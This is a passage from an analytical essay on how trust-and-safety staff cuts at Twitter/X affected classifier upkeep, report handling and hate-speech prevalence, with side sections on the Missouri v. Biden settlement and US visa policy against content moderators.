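Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, and the Court did not rule that the officials had acted lawfully. But she wrote that the plaintiffs had not connected any particular removal to government pressure, and that the platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content", in a passage quoted by Reason. It is similarly hard to prove that Republican pressure caused the layoffs, because companies had their own reasons to cut and a layoff that followed a subpoena was not necessarily caused by it.

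On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump made the plaintiffs' complaint government policy. He signed an order against "federal censorship" that accused the Biden administration of infringing Americans' speech rights "under the guise of combatting 'misinformation'", as the Justice Department quotes it. Nina Jankowicz, who had briefly led a government board on disinformation, told Congress in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025) that the "Censorship Industrial Complex" was a fiction.

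The administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026. For ten years, the settlement bars the Surgeon General's office and two other federal agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove protected speech, according to The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026). Officials may still give platforms information and call a post false, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

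Senator Eric Schmitt filed the lawsuit when he was Missouri's attorney general. In a press release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), his office said the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. But the government admitted no wrongdoing, and the order protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and official posts by the two states, according to Particle News. The order also leaves the companies free to moderate as much as they like.

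The government put more direct pressure on people who work on moderation. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would refuse visas to foreigners responsible for censoring protected speech in the US. The examples in his *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (2025) all concern foreign governments and officials, such as those who demand that American platforms adopt global moderation rules.

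By December, the State Department was applying the policy much more widely. An internal memo told consular staff to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety. Staff were to seek to refuse a visa to anyone they found "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship or attempted censorship" of protected expression in the US, according to Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025). Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has worked in trust and safety at OpenAI and Grindr, objected that the field includes protecting children and preventing fraud. A department spokesperson would not discuss the memo, but said the US did not support foreigners coming to work as "censors muzzling Americans".

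Later that month, the State Department barred five people from entering the United States, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. One was Thierry Breton, a former European Union commissioner, and the French and German governments objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

A coalition of technology researchers sued over the immigration policy. At a hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer argued that the policy targeted people for what they had done with or for foreign governments, not for their speech (Radsch, *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court*, 2026). The judge disagreed and suspended the policy on 14 July while the case continues. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's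 *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026).

These measures can't explain layoffs that happened two or three years earlier, but they may help explain why companies haven't rebuilt their teams, since a platform that needs foreign staff who know other languages and cultures now has to worry about their visas. They are also consistent with the later changes Meta announced in January 2025, when Zuckerberg called the recent elections a cultural tipping point towards prioritising speech.

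### The case for the cuts

Overhiring is the best-supported argument for the layoffs. Meta had 87,314 employees in September 2022, 28% more than a year earlier, according to Botgadget's *Meta lays off 11,000 workers; Zuckerberg says his investments didn’t pay off* (2022). That is an increase of about 19,000, and the two rounds of layoffs together removed only slightly more people than that. *Shell-shocked Meta employees say the massive layoffs are a ‘shit show’* (Williams, 2022) reported that some employees blamed the layoffs on years of wasteful hiring.

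There is also good evidence that platforms removed too much. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day, so this would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily. Meta published the estimate while announcing looser rules, so it had some reason to choose a high figure. But its Oversight Board had already concluded in 2024 that Meta's near-blanket ban on using *shaheed* for people on its dangerous-individuals list restricted far too much legitimate speech.

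Over-removal is a good reason to narrow a rule or raise the threshold for removal, but a weaker reason to dismiss staff, because a company also needs engineers to make its classifiers more precise and reviewers to handle appeals.

The evidence of political bias is harder to judge. Platforms did ban Trump, and the Twitter Files show employees making a highly political decision on doubtful grounds. But Musk chose which documents to release, and a few famous cases can't show whether moderators treated the two parties differently overall. Even a higher suspension rate for conservatives would not settle the question without data on how often each side broke the rules. A better criticism, which doesn't depend on party bias, is that a few private employees had great power over public debate and outsiders could rarely check how they used it. That would justify more transparency and a stronger appeals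 process, which also require staff.

Overhiring could justify part of the fall in Twitter's total trust-and-safety staff, but not the loss of safety engineers, whose number had barely grown before the company was sold.

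## How staff cuts weakened classifiers and enforcement

Twitter still had a large moderation workforce in May 2023 because it had kept most of its contracted moderators, but it had lost four in five of its safety engineers. Moderators mostly review content flagged by classifiers and users, and the classifiers learn from moderators' past decisions. Cutting moderators or engineers can therefore make the other group less effective. There is good evidence that enforcement slowed after the layoffs. Nobody outside the company has measured how much worse the classifiers became, so the claim that they declined rests mainly on how the system works.

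### How Twitter's detection tools depend on staff

X Corp. described two kinds of automated tool besides classifiers in its answers to eSafety and its later reports under the Digital Services Act. Heuristics are simpler rules that engineers write to catch particular keywords or patterns of behaviour. Image matching compares an uploaded picture with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of pictures already identified as illegal.

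Software can't look for a new slur on Twitter until someone learns that it is a slur. Policy staff supply these terms, according to X Corp.'s answers to eSafety, and they often need local knowledge to do so. After Twitter no longer had policy or safety staff in Australia, it had no formal contact with any First Nations organisation up to May 2023, according to the eSafety Commissioner. It had therefore lost one way of hearing about new slurs, though nobody has shown that it missed a particular one for this reason.

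Once the company knows the slur, engineers can write a heuristic for it. X uses heuristics to react quickly to new kinds of abuse, whereas a classifier needs many examples first. A keyword rule will also catch posts that quote the slur or object to it, so moderators have to check at least some of the results.

Moderators' decisions then become training data. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) says the company trains its abuse model on previously detected violations. If a moderator wrongly clears a post because the queue is too long, the model may learn that similar posts are harmless. It also has little chance to learn about abuse that nobody found. X adds random samples of posts to its training data, which should help, but people have to label those too.

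A new classifier also needs people before it can go live. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, a later edition, describes having trained reviewers check each post in a sample of those the software would act on. This measures the tool's precision but not its recall, because the sample excludes posts the software would miss.

After a tool launches, X watches for sudden changes in how many posts it catches and how often users complain or win appeals. Engineers and data scientists investigate anything that looks wrong and repair the tool. With most of Twitter's safety engineers gone, each of those who remained had about five times as many tools to look after, unless the company also retired some. A person has to investigate these changes because the cause can be unclear. If a classifier catches fewer posts this month, there may be less abuse, or users may have found a spelling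 it doesn't recognise.

X published these descriptions after the layoffs, so the process may have been somewhat different in 2022, but it probably depended on people at least as much.

X Corp. told eSafety that automated tools found 71.45% of the tweets it ruled hateful after the takeover, with the rest coming from user reports and other sources. The engineers who maintained those tools were a small part of the trust-and-safety workforce, about 7% if the total includes them. Losing 224 of them put much more of the system at risk than losing 224 moderators would have.

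Like Meta's proactive rates, however, the 71.45% covers only what the company caught, so it doesn't show that the tools were working well.

Classifiers also keep running when their engineers leave. One that worked on 3 November 2022 would have worked about as well on 5 November, the day after Twitter laid off half its staff. It gets worse gradually, as slang changes and small faults go unrepaired. X Corp.'s answers only cover the period up to the end of May 2023, which may be too early to show most of the damage.

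In the three months after the takeover, the share of child sexual exploitation material that Twitter detected proactively fell from 90% to 75%, according to eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*. The company said the rate had since improved.

### Slower responses to user reports

Twitter's median time to respond to reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages, according to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

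Two extra hours for a tweet is a modest change, although a fast-spreading tweet can reach many people in that time. Twitter wasn't unusually slow either. When eSafety later asked other services about reports of terrorist and violent extremist content, Telegram reported 18 hours, while WhatsApp took a day on average, Reddit 1.3 days and Threads 2.5 days. The comparison is rough because the content was different and a few very slow cases can raise an average well above the median.

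The delay for direct messages is more worrying because Twitter had no automated tool to detect hateful conduct in them and relied entirely on user reports, which now took 75% longer to handle. It identified only 18 hateful messages in the 16 months that eSafety asked about. Users of a service that size must have received many more, so Twitter probably missed nearly all of them both before and after the cuts.

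Part of the slowdown probably came from having fewer people to read the reports. The number of contracted moderators fell by only 12% overall, but X Corp. told eSafety that the number whose work could cover hateful conduct fell by 43%, from 949 to 544. Those who remained may have spent only part of their time on hateful conduct, but the 12% figure still greatly understates the loss of capacity in this area.

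X Corp. also said how many reports of hateful conduct it had received from users in Australia and how many it had upheld. Reports rose from about 3,100 a day before the takeover to about 3,800 a day after it, based on totals of about 865,000 over 277 days and 830,000 over 216 days.

| Hateful conduct reports, Australia | Before takeover | After takeover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per day | about 3,120 | about 3,840 | +23% |
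| Upheld reports per day | 26.7 | 28.7 | +7% |
| Share of reports upheld | 0.86% | 0.75% | −13% |

Users reported more tweets each day, and Twitter upheld slightly more of those reports, but a smaller share. If reports rose as much worldwide as they did in Australia, each remaining contractor would have had more than twice as many to handle. But the median response time for tweets rose by a fifth. Perhaps the contractors had spare capacity before, or software closed more of the reports. The contractors may also have spent less time on each report, which would hurt accuracy and the training data.

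eSafety concluded that there was no significant difference in how Twitter treated reports before and after the takeover. In practical terms that seems fair. At the old rate, Twitter would have upheld about 900 more Australian reports over the seven months, or roughly four a day. With this many reports, the fall is too large to put down to chance if each report is independent of the others, though they aren't entirely independent, because many users can report the same tweet. The cause could be hastier review, a narrower reading of the rules or more unfounded reports. The figures fit all three.

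User reports are a poor substitute for automated detection because so few are upheld. Twitter received about 117 reports for every one it upheld before the takeover, and about 134 afterwards. If a classifier starts missing abuse and the company relies on users to find it instead, moderators have to read far more posts for each violation.

### Gaps that may be older than the cuts

X Corp.'s answers showed that Twitter lacked several safeguards, though these gaps can't be attributed to the layoffs without more evidence. Twitter had no detection in direct messages and no tool designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once. It didn't block links to websites dedicated to harmful content, and it had no programme to prioritise reports of hateful conduct from trusted outside experts. It also didn't test whether its recommendation system was amplifying hateful conduct.

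The answers cover a period that began in January 2022, nine months before the sale, and eSafety gives no date on which Twitter lost any of these tools, so it may never have had them. X Corp.'s admission that no full-time employee worked only on hateful conduct may not reflect a cut either, since the number was also zero the day before the takeover.

Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022 and had not replaced it by the following May. Musk had promised in October 2022 to set up a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" before making any major decision about content or reinstating any account.

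Gaps in safeguards that predate staff cuts can make those cuts more harmful. For example, a platform with no automated detection in messages has no backup when it takes longer to answer reports.

### How small losses multiply

How much a cut matters depends on how the layers interact. The numbers in the two examples below are invented, and no platform has published enough data to replace them with real ones.

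In the first example, three layers back each other up, and any of them can stop a harmful item alone. A classifier misses 20% of harmful items, user reports miss 30% of what the classifier let through, and a later sweep by investigators misses 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 harmful items, the number that gets past all three is:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 60

Now suppose a company-wide cut raises every miss rate by half, to 30%, 45% and 15%:

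10,000 × 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 203

The number of harmful items that get through more than triples, to 203, although no layer became more than 50% worse. If only one layer had become 50% worse, 90 would have got through. The other 113 get through because of a common-cause failure, in which one cause weakens several layers at once.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so that items the classifier misses are no harder than others for the remaining layers to catch. This is often false, because a classifier that learned from moderators tends to miss what they miss. For example, a slur in a language that few of the staff read may get past every layer.

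Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items are of this kind and every layer misses them. With the original miss rates for the other 9,500, about 557 items get through instead of 60. After the cut, about 692 get through. The company was much less safe to begin with than the simple calculation suggested, but the cut makes a smaller proportional difference because the layers were never catching those 500 items.

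Layers can also affect each other's workload. When a classifier misses more, users have more to report, the queue grows and moderators have less time for each post, so they miss more too. The total can then be worse than 203 even if the company cut only the classifier team.

The arithmetic is different where software only flags a post and a person has to confirm the violation before anything happens. Here neither step backs up the other, because a harmful item has to get through both for the platform to act on it. If the classifier flags 80% of harmful items and moderators correctly confirm 90% of those, the platform catches:

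0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

If cuts reduce the figures to 70% and 75%, it catches:

0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%

Out of 10,000 harmful items, the platform now misses 4,750 instead of 2,800. Hiring more moderators can't fully make up for a weaker classifier in this arrangement, because even perfect moderators would catch only the 70% of harmful items that the software sends them.

This example also assumes that moderators are equally likely to confirm any harmful item the software flags. In practice, a weaker classifier might still find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, which would make the moderators' job easier and might raise their 75%. If the weaker classifier also flags more innocent posts, those will fill the queue and push the figure down.

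X relies mostly on software to restrict the reach of hateful posts and on people to remove them. The country figures in X's report for April to September add up to about 383,000 labels restricting the reach of such posts in the European Union, of which software alone applied about 272,000, or 71%. X deleted only about 3,150 posts in the EU for breaking its hateful conduct rule, and a person made the decision in about 96% of those cases. Cutting engineers would therefore mainly affect the labels, while cutting moderators would mainly affect the removals.

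### Whether better automation can replace the staff

Some people would say these losses don't matter much, because Twitter had too many people maintaining old tools and a small team with better software can do the same work faster. Software can check every public post, which no number of moderators could do. Newer language models can also apply a written rule with few or no labelled examples, so a company using them may need fewer decisions from reviewers as training data.

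X reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98.65% in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compared the EU filings of eight platforms. If X really caught nearly 99% of all the rule-breaking posts on the service, the loss of engineers three years earlier would seem to have done no lasting harm.

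X probably didn't measure recall on ordinary posts, however. It also reported an accuracy of 98.84%, and the three figures together imply how many of the tested items broke the rules:

- Out of 10,000 items, an accuracy of 98.84% means 116 mistakes.
- A recall of 98.65% means the software missed 1.35% of the rule-breaking items.
- A precision of 99.8% means its false alarms were equal to about 0.2% of the rule-breaking items.
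- Mistakes therefore come to about 1.55% of the rule-breaking items, and 116 ÷ 0.0155 is about 7,500.

So about three quarters of the tested items broke the rules. Nearly all posts on a real platform are harmless, which suggests that X tested its software on posts already flagged as suspicious. A recall figure from such a test leaves out rule-breaking posts that were never flagged. The calculation assumes that X measured all three figures on the same items, and it may not hold if X averaged them across languages or policies.

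Facebook reported a recall of only 52%, a precision of 96% and an accuracy that rounds to 100%. These figures are only consistent if almost all the items tested were harmless, as ordinary posts are. Facebook's software may look worse than X's mainly because Facebook gave it a harder and more realistic test.

There are other reasons to be cautious about X's figures. X gave them for only seven of the EU's 24 official languages, and they don't match its other filings with the EU. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. X reported making almost all of its decisions without automation and on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. In its summary report, X claimed 20.87 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained none of them. The researchers suspect that separate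 teams handle the two kinds of filing.

X has also published a more flattering figure. It put posts that broke its rules at 0.0123% of all posts in the first half of 2024, Digiday reported. X calculated this by dividing the number of posts it had removed or labelled by the total number of posts. If its software had caught half as many violations, the rate would have halved, making the platform look cleaner.

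In its report for April to September, X used appeals as the indicator of its error rate, giving the number of complaints about its decisions and the number that succeeded. These figures are a poor measure of the abuse X missed, because users appeal penalties, and nobody is penalized for a post that X misses. According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, independent experts told Facebook in 2019 that it should publish reversal rates but not make them its only public measure of accuracy. They also asked for precision and recall.

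X's figures show that it still runs automated moderation on a large scale and that most of what its software flagged in testing broke a rule. They can't show whether X catches more or less abuse than Twitter did in 2022. To show that, X would need to have people label random samples of the posts it leaves up and publish the results alongside a comparable figure from before the takeover. A regulator might force X to answer, but the process over a later Australian notice to X Corp. was still going on in March 2025, according to eSafety (2025), whose report contains no new answers from the company.

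X has also cut the people who could check its software. An earlier EU report listed 2,294 moderators, as the Daily Dot reported, which is close to the figure X Corp. had given eSafety for May 2023. The later report lists 1,275, 44% fewer, and about a third of them had been in the job for less than a year. Better automation may have made the moderators it cut unnecessary, but some languages now have almost no reviewers. The earlier report listed one moderator who spoke Dutch, for 9 million users in the Netherlands, and the later one lists none. X's software still restricted the reach of 26,612 posts there for hateful conduct in six months, more than in any other EU country except France, Germany and Spain. Many of those posts may have been in English, but none of the listed moderators could have checked the software's decisions on the ones in Dutch.

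## Hate speech on Twitter after the takeover

Hateful posts became more common on Twitter around the time Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In the longest study, which runs to June 2023, the weekly number of English posts with hateful slurs was about 50% higher after the purchase than before. Shorter studies found rises ranging from 9% to nearly 500%. It is much less certain whether more people saw these posts. No study separates the effect of the staff cuts from the other changes that autumn.

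### The first slur counts

The most dramatic figures cover the shortest periods. Just after the takeover, the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies online extremism, tweeted that over 12 hours, use of the n-word had risen nearly 500% above its previous average. It added that posts on the forum 4chan were encouraging people to spread slurs on Twitter. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (Barrie, 2022) quotes the tweet.

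Another early count found 84 tweets an hour with hateful terms in the week before the takeover and 398 an hour just after midnight on 28 October. The rate soon fell a long way, perhaps almost to its old level, according to Stray (2026), in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that slurs against Black Americans on Twitter tripled from an average of 1,282 a day before the takeover to 3,876 after it. Slurs against gay men rose by 58%, from 2,506 a day to 3,964. Frenkel and Conger reported these figures in December 2022 in *Hate Speech's Rise on Twitter Is Unprecedented, Researchers Find*.

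Like any keyword rule, a slur count also catches posts that object to the word. In an extreme example from Jikeli and Soemer's *Conversations About Jews on Twitter*, one antisemitic slur appeared in eight or nine tweets on a typical day in 2022, but in 1,047 on 24 October. All but 13 of those were retweets of one woman's complaint about a user who had the slur in his name.

*X-posing Free Speech* (Arun, Chhatani et al., 2024) examines about a million English tweets containing any of 32 slurs, from the month before the takeover and the month after. It reports that tweets with these words rose by 33%, but also that hateful tweets rose by only 9%, from 15,337 a day to 16,658. These figures are hard to reconcile. A million tweets over 63 days is about 16,000 a day, so the daily averages seem to cover all the tweets collected, and 9% is probably the better estimate of the increase in tweets containing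 the slurs.

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, followed 195 users who had posted hate in October or November 2022. The share of hate in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, and later peaks were still higher than any in the month before it. This suggests that the rise came partly from existing users changing their behaviour, not only from newcomers. But choosing users because they had posted hate in those two months would exaggerate the change if hate was more common in November, since the sample would then include more people whose hateful posting peaked that month.

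### The longest count

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, is stronger because it covers more time and compares hate speech with ordinary activity. It sampled English posts from random five-minute intervals on each day from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023.

The researchers first collected posts that contained a word from a list of hateful terms. They kept only those that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. They also removed sexually explicit posts, many of which used the same words without hostility. When they checked 100 random posts by hand before this filtering, 44 were clearly harmful. In another 100 taken after filtering, 91 were. About 91% of the posts that the filter kept were therefore harmful, but the share of harmful posts it removed is unknown.

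As a baseline, the researchers collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell". The table gives weekly averages, which they scaled up from the sampled minutes.

| Weekly average | Before purchase | After purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
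| Likes on baseline posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

Hateful posts therefore grew by about 38% relative to ordinary activity.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for likes. According to the abstract, likes on hateful posts doubled, but according to the introduction they rose 70%, which the averages in the results support. The baseline increase, for likes in general, is 4% in the introduction and 24% in the results section, but the averages printed there work out to 32%. Likes on hateful posts grew faster than likes in general, but the gap was much smaller than the introduction suggests.

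The study is based on about 3,000 hateful posts, or roughly 40 a week, so one event can change the weekly figure a lot. The largest weekly spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light after the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Excluding that week, hateful posts rose 44%.

Hickey and colleagues also measured only the most blatant abuse. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages, based on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers labeled. Hickey and colleagues' averages come to about 310 a day before the purchase. They counted only English posts, but that can't explain a roughly 700-fold gap. Most hateful tweets must lack the listed slurs or fail the toxicity test, and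 the number of those tweets may have grown by more or less than 50%.

The rise also varied by target. Posts with a transphobic slur more than tripled, from 115 to 418 a week, while racist posts rose by 42% and homophobic posts by about a third.

Hate was still elevated in May 2023. Stray describes a collapse that summer, but the data end on 9 June, after the researchers lost access to Twitter's data, so these counts can't show whether hate was still above its old level in 2025 or 2026. Stray wrote in April 2026 that people inside and outside the company seemed to have lost interest in the question since mid-2023.

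### Antisemitic tweets

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, and the technology firm CASM counted antisemitic tweets in English. *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023) found that the weekly average more than doubled, from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it. The count ran from June 2022 to early February 2023, so it covers more than a brief burst of trolling.

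The lead author explained the method in an article for general readers, Miller (2023), *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over*. The team started with over a million tweets containing any of 119 words and phrases related to antisemitism. They then combined 22 existing hate-detection algorithms to pick out the tweets that could reasonably be read as antisemitic. Miller estimated that the combined system was correct about 75% of the time.

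With an error rate that high, more tweets about Jews would produce more false alarms. Jikeli and Soemer found that tweets with the word "Jews" rose from about 23,500 a day between January and September 2022 to about 55,900 a day between 1 October and 6 November. The highest peak came on 16 October, 11 days before the takeover, when Donald Trump complained that American Jews did not appreciate him enough. Another peak followed antisemitic posts by the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West. There was no peak on the day of the takeover or the day after.

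Many of these tweets condemned antisemitism. But when Jikeli and Soemer read a random sample of 100 from 30 October, they judged 18 to be antisemitic. In their samples from 2019 to 2021, the yearly figure was between 7% and 11%. Because the 30 October sample was small, the true share that day could plausibly have been between 11% and 27%. The result still suggests that antisemitic tweets increased faster than the conversation as a whole.

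The ISD team also missed any tweets taken down before it collected the data in early December 2022. Tweets from June had six months to disappear and those from late November had about a week, so the undercount is larger for the earlier months. Tonneau and colleagues found that a fifth of hateful tweets were missing after five months. A rough correction is to assume that the same share of antisemitic tweets from before the takeover was missing. The earlier average would then be about 7,750 a week, and the rise would still be large, at about 65% instead of 106%.

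The same timing may explain an odd result in ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023). When ISD later tried to retrieve the antisemitic tweets again, 12% of those posted after the takeover were gone, compared with 6% of those posted before it. ISD took this as a sign that Twitter might be removing a larger share than before. But the older tweets had been online for weeks or months before ISD first collected them, so Twitter had probably already deleted the easiest cases, and some users had probably deleted their own.

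The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, found the opposite. Twitter acted on 60% of the antisemitic tweets the group reported before the takeover and only 30% of those it reported afterwards, according to Frenkel and Conger. This is better evidence of weaker enforcement because the group knew which tweets it had reported, although it may have reported different kinds of tweets in each period.

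### Whether fewer people saw the posts

Musk replied that these counts measured the wrong thing. On 23 November 2022, he tweeted a graph to show that "hate speech impressions", or views of hateful tweets, were a third below their level before the spike. He had already promised to limit the visibility of hateful tweets.

Musk's choice of measure was reasonable, for the same reason that Meta bases prevalence on views rather than posts. But he didn't define hate speech or explain his method. In December he promised weekly figures, but Stray could find only one further graph, from March 2023.

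Some arithmetic shows what the claim requires. If hateful posts rose by 50% while total views of them fell by a third, the average views per hateful post must have changed by:

(0.667 ÷ 1.5) − 1 ≈ −56%

Researchers have no view counts from before the purchase, so they use likes and reposts instead. Hickey and colleagues checked how well these track views using posts from 2023, for which they had view counts. Likes were a usable guide, with a correlation of 0.61, but reposts were a weak one, at 0.37. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rank posts in exactly the same order.

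The table shows average engagement per post from Hickey and colleagues and the ISD study. For Barrie's accounts, it shows the estimated change in an account's daily engagement, adjusted for how much the account tweeted.

| What the researchers followed | Likes | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts, to June 2023 | 2.4 → 2.7 | 2.45 → 2.38 |
| Baseline posts, to June 2023 | 9.3 → 10.0 | 2.16 → 1.48 |
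| Antisemitic tweets, to February 2023 | 6.4 → 6 | 1.2 → 1 |
| Accounts close to far-right networks, to November 2022 | +14% | +70% |
| Other accounts that bought a blue tick, to November 2022 | +4% | +28% |

In these results, antisemitic tweets got slightly less engagement after the takeover, but hateful posts in general got slightly more likes. Barrie found a much bigger increase, but he tracked accounts rather than hateful posts. His main sample was 961 accounts that bought a blue tick in the first days it was on sale and were central to far-right networks. In the first month after the takeover, retweets of their posts rose about 34% more, and likes 10% more, than for 933 other buyers.

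That second sample makes Barrie's study one of the few with a comparison group. The comparison rules out a general rise in Twitter traffic as the whole explanation, but it can't show whether Twitter's software promoted the far-right accounts or more people who liked them had become active. Barrie favours the second explanation. The comparison may understate the effect, because the other buyers paid for a tick almost at once and so may also have been unusually keen on Musk.

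Arun and colleagues also found that engagement increased, with new retweet links to hateful tweets by the most persistent posters rising from about 1,800 a day to 4,800. These figures are totals, so the rise may partly reflect more hateful tweets rather than more retweets per tweet.

No study found anything close to a 56% fall in engagement. Views could have fallen without likes falling as much, for example if Twitter hid hateful tweets from strangers but still showed them to sympathetic followers. Outsiders can't rule that out without X's view counts.

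In July 2023, X announced that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts under its hateful conduct policy, and that these posts reached 81% fewer people than a "healthy" post. Most of the engagement data above predate the labels, which began in April 2023, so they can't be used to test this claim directly.

The 81% loss of reach may well be accurate, but it covers only the posts that X found and labelled. If X applied the 700,000 labels over about 100 days, it labelled about 7,000 posts a day. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that there were 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages in September 2022. If that volume and their definition still applied, X would have labelled about 3% of hateful posts. Reducing the reach of those posts by 81% would reduce the average reach of all hateful posts by only about 2.5%. X may also have demoted other posts without labelling them.

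The figure also compares different posts. A hateful post might have reached few people even without a label, because its author had few followers or most readers disliked it.

The same objection applies to the one outside analysis that supports X. Twitter gave Sprinklr, an analytics firm, its internal list of over 300 slurs. Sprinklr looked at every public post that used one in January and February 2023 and found that toxic posts got a third as many views as non-toxic ones, according to Stray. But hateful posts probably reached fewer people than other posts before Musk arrived, too. In Hickey and colleagues' data, they got about a quarter as many likes as baseline posts both before and after the purchase.

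### What Twitter removed before the takeover

Before the takeover, Twitter enforced its rules less than they implied, so there was less enforcement for the layoffs to weaken. The European Commission's 2022 review found that Twitter had become slower at handling reports of hate speech and was removing less of it before Musk bought the company.

Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets from a complete record of the 375 million posted over 24 hours from 21 September 2022, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Compared with harmless tweets, hateful ones were only slightly more likely to have disappeared, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points more likely. Twitter had removed violent hate no more often than other hate. Violent hate also got at least as much early engagement as comparable tweets,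 so there was no sign that Twitter had limited its reach.

Almost four of those five months fell under Musk, so the new management could be responsible. Tonneau and colleagues mostly blame the old team, because it was still in place for about the first month and had not promptly removed even the most obvious violent hate. Excluding accounts that Musk reinstated did not change the results. They also cite an earlier estimate that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month. Their conclusion is convincing, although a second check in October 2022 would have settled it.

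This limits how much of the later rise can come from Twitter deleting fewer posts. If the old team removed 20 of every 100 hateful tweets and the new one removed none, the number left online would rise from 80 to 100, a 25% increase. Hickey and colleagues measured a rise of about 50%. Unless the old team had been much better at removing slurs than other hate speech, people must also have posted more slurs.

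A suspended user can no longer post from that account, and the risk of suspension may deter others. X's suspensions for hateful conduct fell from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024, according to Stray. This is probably the biggest documented change in enforcement, but it reflects a decision to use milder penalties as well as any loss of staff.

In September 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 300 hateful posts to X and found 86% still online a week later. That is poor enforcement, but the group has no matching test from before the takeover, so we can't tell from this result whether enforcement got worse. Tonneau and colleagues' findings suggest that the old Twitter might not have done much better.

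More moderators could have reduced how much hate people saw, even though the old Twitter didn't get much benefit from its larger team. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and moderators review the top of the list. With the number of moderators X reported in late 2023, this system would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. It would have worked reasonably well in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

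### Why the studies can't isolate the staff cuts

The mass layoffs of 4 November can't have started the rise in hate speech, because slurs spiked a week earlier, on 28 October, and Hickey and colleagues found that hate speech was already rising before the purchase. Users seem to have expected looser moderation, since Musk had been promising it for months. The news that he had taken over was enough to set off the trolling campaign on 4chan.

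The layoffs could still have helped keep hate speech high after the initial spike. A trolling campaign would normally fade within days or weeks, but the increase lasted at least seven months. Weaker enforcement is a plausible reason. Hickey and colleagues suggest that company policies may have sustained the increase, though they make no causal claim.

Several other events could have had the same effect. The US midterm elections took place four days after the layoffs. The amnesty for suspended accounts followed in late November, and some of those accounts had been suspended for this kind of post. Musk also kept signalling that he wanted fewer limits on speech. Miller, who has tracked online hate for about a decade, thinks the changes to moderation were "only partly to blame" and that the publicity around Musk also attracted people who had clashed with the old rules.

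New accounts explain only a little of the rise in antisemitic tweets. ISD found 3,855 accounts that were created in the days after the takeover and posted at least one antisemitic tweet. Such accounts were created at more than triple the earlier rate, but they made up less than 3% of all the accounts in the study that posted an antisemitic tweet.

In April 2023, Twitter deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, and the Bud Light boycott began the same month. The effect of the rule change on the rise in transphobic posts can't be separated from that of the boycott. Hickey and colleagues left out the week with the most transphobic posts, but the boycott lasted longer than a week.

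A better test would compare hate speech across languages that lost different amounts of staff, since the cuts were deeper in Asia and the Pacific than worldwide. If staffing drove the rise, hate speech should have grown most in the languages that lost the most moderators and policy specialists, while Musk's statements and the amnesty would have affected more languages. The test would need staff numbers by language from before and after the layoffs, and hate speech data in several languages, but the longest study and the ISD count cover only English.

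## Child abuse material, state propaganda and fake accounts after the cuts

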